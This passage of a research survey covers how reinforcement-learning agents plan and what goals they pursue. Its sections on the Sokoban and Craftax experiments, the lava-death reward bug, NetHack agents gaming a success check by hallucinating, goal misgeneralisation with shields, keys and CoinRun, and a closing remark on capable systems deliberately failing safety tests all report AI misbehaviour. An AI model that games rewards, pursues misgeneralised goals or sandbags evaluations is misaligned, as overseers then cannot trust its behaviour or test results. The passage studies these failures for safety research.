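One set of probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that cell and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the cell. Each probe predicts the class with the highest *l*ₖ. It has only 160 weights and receives information from a single cell, so it can hardly compute a route by itself. Control probes of the same kind, trained on the raw board, did much worse.

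The predictions for all the cells formed paths that usually connected boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before acting, the decoded plan matched its later moves more closely with each update.

To test whether the agent used these plans, they edited its memory. Adding a probe's weights to the numbers for a cell,

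$$g' = g + w_k$$

pushes the network towards representing class *k* there. The researchers used levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34%. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

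These were specially designed levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) criticizes most of them for not requiring long-term planning, and uses harder levels for its own probes and edits.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined how such a network builds its plan. They didn't need probes, because individual channels, each holding one number per cell, already represented movement in a particular direction. Erasing the stored contents of 59 of these "path channels" reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Direct edits to the player's path channels changed the next move as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. They attribute this difference to probes also picking up channels that merely correlate with the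 plan.

The connections between the path channels are the closest thing to a predictive model in these experiments. If a channel signals that a box will move right from one cell, the connections extend the signal to the next cell on the right, where the box would end up, so the weights encode the effect of the action. Obstacles produce negative signals, which travel back along the path and erase it so that another route can replace it. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board. They found the same kinds of connection in four other separately trained networks.

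### The closest experiment in Craftax

Plans are unusually easy to find in agents trained on Sokoban, because the whole board is visible, every move has a predictable result, and the network's memory matches the board cell by cell. In Craftax, most of the map is hidden, creatures move at random, and an ordinary recurrent network stores its memory as one long list of numbers with no spatial layout. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

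Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, came closest to repeating the work in Craftax. They turned the game into ForageWorld, where food runs out locally, predators chase the player, and the reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half. Their recurrent PPO agents first explored a new map in widening loops and later took direct routes back to feeding places. They tended to return to places where they had eaten less often and met fewer predators. This behaviour suggests memory, and agents without recurrent memory did much worse.

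The researchers then trained linear decoders on the agents' memory. When the agents had also been trained to output their own position, the decoders could predict the player's position relative to the starting point up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, more accurately than a baseline based on average movement. With PPO's ordinary objective alone, the decoders did no better than chance.

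A decoder can also predict the player's future position from the agent's memory even if that memory contains no plan. The agents often returned to their starting point, and the map has edges, so the player's current position is enough to predict the general direction of later movement. A stronger control would give a decoder only the current position and measure how much the rest of the memory improves its predictions. The experiment also didn't edit the supposed plan to see whether the agent followed the change, which is the test that made the Sokoban result convincing.

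### Judging an agent by its own map

Decoding can also help explain mistakes. If an agent walks away from its goal, it may be pursuing something else, or it may have the goal's location wrong. It is often impossible to tell which from behaviour alone, because both can lead to the same wrong turn.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, navigate MiniGrid mazes. The model received the whole maze as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember hidden areas. The researchers trained a small neural network to decode the contents of each cell from the model's internal activity, and they call the result a cognitive map.

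Roughly 70% of cells in the decoded maps were correct. The walls were unclear, but the maps usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, with an average error below two cells even in the largest mazes. A linear probe reached only 39% on mazes where the neural network reached 76%. Extracting the information therefore takes some computation, which makes it harder to tell how much of the map comes from the language model and how much from the decoder.

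The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. A mistaken map could therefore account for many errors that otherwise look like a failure to pursue the goal. But some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze. The agent's behaviour also fit the real maze better overall, with about 87% of its moves right there, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map.

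Arghal and colleagues also decoded the agent's upcoming moves. Their decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%. One explanation is that the model needs less information about the whole maze once it has chosen a move.

Editing the model's internal activity worked less well than in Sokoban. Changing a single layer at the positions used for decoding had no effect on the agent's moves. Edits worked only when they covered all layers together, and only at the text describing the maze or immediately before the answer. The decoded maps may therefore explain the agent's mistakes, but the experiment doesn't establish that the agent uses them to choose its moves.

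## What do trained agents actually pursue?

Naderi and colleagues' Craftax-Classic agent died by stepping into lava in about seven games out of ten. The most likely cause is a mistake in the game's reward that let the agent die in lava without a penalty. In other experiments the reward was correct, but agents still learned to pursue something slightly different, such as keys they had no use for.

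### Intention, reward and goal

The behaviour a designer wants can differ from the behaviour the program rewards, and both can differ from the goal an observer attributes to the trained agent. For example, Hafner meant one of Crafter's achievements to mark "waking up safely after sleeping", which at night usually requires a shelter, but in the code a short nap in daylight is enough. An agent that naps early in every game might be pursuing rest or the reward for waking, and we can't tell which just by watching it nap.

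The code, which determines the reward agents learn from, also differs slightly from the written rule that each new achievement earns 1. Hafner's program adds 1 to the reward on any step that unlocks something new, however many achievements it unlocks. The difference rarely matters, but a player who wakes up and drinks for the first time in a game on the same step gets 1 instead of 2.

A reward is misspecified if unwanted behaviour earns more of it than the intended behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct and the agent is competent, but in a new situation the agent pursues something that only correlated with the reward during training. Comparing the total reward for the two behaviours usually distinguishes these problems. If the unwanted behaviour earns more than the intended behaviour would have, the reward is misspecified. If it earns less, the agent has learned the wrong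 goal or lacks the skill to do better.

### Why one agent kept walking into lava

Lava ended 69.0% of the 10,000 games that Naderi and colleagues recorded. The share was 78.0% among games where the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% among the rest.

Hafner meant the reward to penalise stepping into lava. He gave dying no separate penalty because the reward already penalises lost health, and he listed lava among the ways for health to reach zero. The original code implements this by setting the player's health to zero on contact with lava, then adding a tenth of the change in health to the reward. Stepping into lava at full health therefore lowers the reward by 0.9.

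Until version 1.6.0 fixed the bug, Craftax-Classic gave no negative reward for the health an agent lost by dying in lava. In their 2024 paper, Matthews and colleagues don't mention lava when they compare their game with Crafter. A C++ port of their game, based on version 1.6.1, still lists lava as an ending separate from death. This separation may have caused the bug, since a program that ends the game directly can easily skip the change in health. Naderi and colleagues don't give the version they used, but they write that lava brings no negative reward, which fits the versions before the fix.

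They also explain why staying alive can have negative value once few rewards remain. A player at full health can gain a health point only after losing one. If the loss comes at step *D* and the recovery at a later step *U*, the two together are worth

$$-0.1\,\gamma^{D-1} + 0.1\,\gamma^{U-1} < 0$$

With γ = 0.99 and a recovery 26 steps after an immediate loss, the result is −0.023.

The same reasoning extends to a whole life. Let *h* be the player's health now and *H*ₖ the health *k* steps later, with *H*₀ = *h* and zero after death. Leaving achievements aside, the discounted reward still to come is

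$$V = \sum_{k\ge1} \gamma^{k-1}\,\frac{H_k - H_{k-1}}{10} = -\frac{h}{10} + \frac{1-\gamma}{10}\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}H_k$$

Health is always between 0 and 9, so for a player at full health this value ranges from −0.9, for dying at once, to 0, for never losing a point. Under Crafter's original rule, stepping into lava is therefore the worst thing such a player can do. If lava carries no penalty, stepping into it gives 0, the same as never losing health.

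The table shows this for a player at full health who has run out of water, finds none, and has no achievements within reach. The player loses one health point every 16 steps and dies after 144 steps.

| Choice | Original rule | Free lava | Free lava, extra −2 for dying |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step into lava now | −0.90 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Stay and die of thirst | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.92 |

When death in lava carries no penalty, the agent's choice is correct under the reward it trained on, but it would be wrong under either of the other rules. The versions without a lava penalty could also penalize other deaths too heavily, which made lava even more attractive.

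Most of the lava deaths happened before the agent had achieved everything, so they don't fit Naderi and colleagues' claim that an agent which has achieved everything should welcome death. By their figures, about 60% of these deaths happened in games in which the agent collected no diamond. The agent ate a plant in only about 1,900 of the 10,000 games, so in at least 5,000 of the 6,900 lava deaths it hadn't eaten one.

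Distance can explain these deaths. If a thirsty player at full health is certain to reach a diamond in 100 steps, the diamond is worth 0.37 after discounting. Losing six health points on the way reduces the return by 0.36, so the trip is barely worthwhile. The agent usually has no diamond in view and no memory of where one might be. The balance is far worse for a sapling that still needs hundreds of steps to ripen.

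The share of lava deaths is higher after the agent mines a diamond, perhaps partly because diamonds and lava both lie deep inside the mountains.

### The moment before death

Just before the agent stepped into lava, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, yet its health was still full in 57.2%. This is roughly when dying would maximise the faulty reward. An empty supply does not reduce the reward until health begins to fall, so the agent can keep looking for achievements until then and die before the losses start. If the agent were entering lava by accident, we would not expect nearly all the deaths to occur when supplies were low, unless supplies were nearly always low by that stage of the game. Comparing these deaths with moments when the agent stood beside lava and stayed out would settle whether low supplies were linked to stepping in.

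The critic predicted a negative future reward before 71.84% of the lava deaths. Naderi and colleagues call situations with a negative prediction "depressed states". But if stepping into lava carries no penalty and the policy is certain to do it next, the correct prediction is exactly zero, so a small error is enough to make the prediction negative. The percentage would be more informative if the size of the predictions were reported too.

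The table also predicts the behavior of the researchers' second agent, which lost 2 extra points for any death and stopped ending its games in lava. By the same calculation, a penalty of about 0.6 would have been enough to keep the thirsty player at full health out of the lava, so Crafter's original penalty of 0.9 would also have worked.

The second agent's better results with diamonds and plants are harder to attribute to the penalty, because each agent was trained only once and their learning rate schedules differed. The penalised agent's learning rate fell to zero over its 10 billion steps, while the original agent's was set to fall over 100 billion and had dropped by only a tenth after 10 billion. Craftax agents tend to improve as the learning rate falls, so the schedule may explain part of the gain.

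Naderi and colleagues compare the agent with successful people who become depressed. They cite Viktor Frankl's account of prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp, some of whom lost all sense of meaning and ran to the electric fence, and conclude that agents need a deeper meaning than external reward. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the agent to have a mood, is that training favoured whatever behaviour was rewarded. This explains why the agent left when its supplies ran low, why it left so many achievements undone, and why changing the reward by two points stopped the behaviour. The critic's low estimates late in the game are also mostly correct, because few rewards remain.

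"Following the reward" is shorthand, though. The trained network doesn't receive the reward as an input, and its weights no longer change. If a new version of the game gave a penalty of 0.9 for stepping into lava, the agent would presumably keep doing it, because the old reward shaped its behaviour. Only further training with the new reward would correct this.

### Other rewards that taught the wrong lesson

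The flat reward in Matthews and colleagues' early experiments with Craftax caused a milder problem. Every achievement earned 1 point, so agents sensibly learned to avoid the dungeon, where they usually died soon after arriving. If an agent expected to earn two more points on the surface, entering the dungeon instead would have earned it only one. Raising the reward for entering to 3 points makes the dungeon the better choice.

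As a side effect of the new weights, the strongest of the original agents neglected zombies and plants. This was a reasonable trade-off if the goal is the highest return. If the goal is an agent that can do everything on the list, which is closer to what the Crafter score measures, the reward encourages the wrong behavior. The agents' success rate against zombies fell, but they may have lost the skill or just left the surface sooner. Blocking the ladder and putting a zombie in front of the agent would show which.

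*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) trained NetHack agents with an additional reward based on a language model's preferences between pairs of game messages. In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The success check used the symbols next to the player. Some agents learned to make their character hallucinate, which causes creatures to appear as other creatures at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the task was counted as complete.

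The agents met the target exactly as the program defined it, so this is another misspecified reward. The researchers attribute the trick to the combination of the task reward and the language model's preferences, since neither produced it alone. Checking each reward separately would not have revealed the problem.

### Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

In all these cases, the unwanted behaviour earned more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied agents whose unwanted behaviour earned less reward.

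One of their grid worlds has apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster attacks it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the attack destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields are therefore valuable at first, but once the monsters are gone only apples are worth collecting.

Agents trained on 25-step episodes hardly ever saw the later stage, when no monsters were left. When the researchers let them play for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the last monster had disappeared, while agents trained on longer episodes switched to apples. The reward was the same for both groups and was correct throughout, since a useless shield never earned anything.

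In another of their grid worlds, the agent earns reward for chopping down trees, and new trees grow faster when more are left standing. An unskilled agent can chop as fast as it is able without doing harm. As the agent improved, it cleared almost the whole map and growth nearly stopped. The agent's own progress created this unfamiliar situation, without any change by the researchers. Because training continued, the agent eventually learned to leave some trees standing.

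Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested a similar confusion between means and ends in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. With *k* keys and *c* chests, the most it can open is

$$\min(k, c)$$

The training mazes had more chests than keys. In a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key opens a chest, so an agent that values keys for their own sake does as well as one that values chests. The test mazes had more keys than chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless, but the trained agents kept collecting them.

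The researchers showed the same effect in CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. This retained skill distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from an ordinary failure on unfamiliar levels.

These experiments would be hard to replicate in Crafter as it stands, because Crafter also rewards the intermediate steps. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe on a map without diamonds still earns a legitimate reward. A fair version would reward only the diamond during training, then test whether the agent still makes pickaxes on maps without diamonds. But agents seldom find a diamond without the intermediate rewards, so the experimenter would need another way to train them.

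### Can training remove the ambiguity?

The obvious remedy is to train agents in some situations where the two goals require different behaviour. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. This works only if the designer has anticipated the wrong goal.

Such levels can also have little influence on ordinary training when they are rare. If they make up a fraction ε of all levels, and an agent with the wrong goal loses a return of *r* on each, its average loss is ε*r* per level. With ε = 0.001 and *r* = 1, that is only 0.001.

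Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a different objective in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. It looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\lambda}\; \mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \lambda)$$

Here λ is a level, and regret is again the shortfall from the best possible return. In the example, the worst-case regret is 1 however rare the revealing levels are, so it exposes the wrong goal even when the average return does not. The researchers prove that a policy with close to the best average return can still misgeneralise, but one with close to the smallest worst-case regret cannot.

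In practice, this means training more often on levels with high regret. In the researchers' grid worlds, including one with keys and chests, agents trained this way were more likely to keep the intended goal than agents trained on random levels, but this didn't always work. The method depends on finding levels that reveal when an agent has learned the wrong goal, and on measuring their regret, which researchers can only estimate in full Craftax.

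Minimax-regret training also can't repair a faulty reward, because it calculates regret from that reward. In the version of Craftax-Classic that doesn't penalize stepping into lava, an agent that does so at the right moment has little or no regret. The extra penalty for dying fixes the reward but doesn't help when an agent values keys above chests.

### Which experiments can tell two goals apart?

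Suppose an observer wants to know whether an agent is after keys or chests. For each goal *g*, the observer estimates π_g(*a* | *s*), the probability that an agent with that goal takes action *a* in situation *s*. After a series of actions, the evidence for keys over chests is

$$\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{keys}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{chests}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If both goals lead to the same action, the term for that step is zero. Even a million training games in which keys and chests go together therefore provide no evidence about which one the agent pursues. A few tests in which the goals lead to different actions can provide strong evidence. Suppose a key-seeker facing a spare key and a chest takes the key 80% of the time, and a chest-seeker does so 10% of the time. Seeing the agent take the key once multiplies the odds that it is a key-seeker rather than a chest-seeker by eight,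 and seeing it do so in three independent tests multiplies them by 512.

Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that an experimenter who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and they doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

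They ran some simple tests of this kind on their language-model agent in MiniGrid mazes. First, they mirrored, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's performance. An agent with a habit of heading for one corner would have done worse in some of the altered mazes, so such a habit is unlikely to explain its performance.

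Next, the researchers added a key. When the agent needed it to open a door, it picked up the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In a third maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

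The last figure suggests an attraction to keys, but confirming it requires knowing how often the agent takes the same route when no key is there. The researchers ran a maze without the key but don't report this number. The agent succeeded 71.4% of the time with the key and 75.5% without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. Nobody trained this model to collect keys, so any attraction to them may come from the many stories and games in which keys are useful.

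The same method would suit the lava deaths. Naderi and colleagues edited the critic's input, but they didn't test how similar edits would change the policy's choice beside lava. The table shows what some competing explanations predict for an agent standing next to lava with a full set of tools.

| Explanation | Supplies full | Supplies nearly gone | Supplies nearly gone, diamond in front |
|---|---|---|---|
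| It hasn't learned to avoid lava | Sometimes steps in | Steps in equally often | Steps in equally often |
| It treats a full set of tools as the end of the game | Steps in | Steps in | Steps in |
| It avoids coming health losses | Stays out | Steps in | Mines the diamond first |

An experimenter could test what the first agent had learned by freezing it and running it many times from each edited scene. The penalised agent's behaviour shows what the reward trains an agent to do, but it doesn't show what the first agent had learned, because the penalised agent is a different network with a different training history.

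### From grid worlds to larger systems

These mistakes are easier to trace in small games than in larger systems. A researcher can read the few lines of code that penalise lava, work out how much reward the best behaviour would earn, correct the rule and train again. In a larger system, the reward may come from human ratings or from another model, and nobody can calculate the best possible behaviour. The grid worlds show that an agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal and pursue it skilfully.

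These examples don't show how often agents learn unintended goals elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues deliberately made chests outnumber keys, and Shah and colleagues cut the episodes short so that the monsters would seldom run out. A system trained on far more varied situations may encounter many in which the intended goal and the alternatives call for different actions. But a more capable system can find more ways to exploit a faulty reward, as the NetHack agents did after an additional reward changed how they played.

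These tests may also work less well on larger systems, because they assume that an agent behaves in the test as it would anywhere else. A Craftax-Classic agent without memory acts only on the current view, so it has little means of behaving differently in a test. Arghal and colleagues note that a more capable system with the wrong goal could still behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if that served the goal. They therefore combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside the network. Even then, they had to let their agent see the whole maze. When part of it was hidden, language models, including the most advanced ones they tried, did poorly, and the researchers could no longer tell a lack of skill from a lack of purpose.
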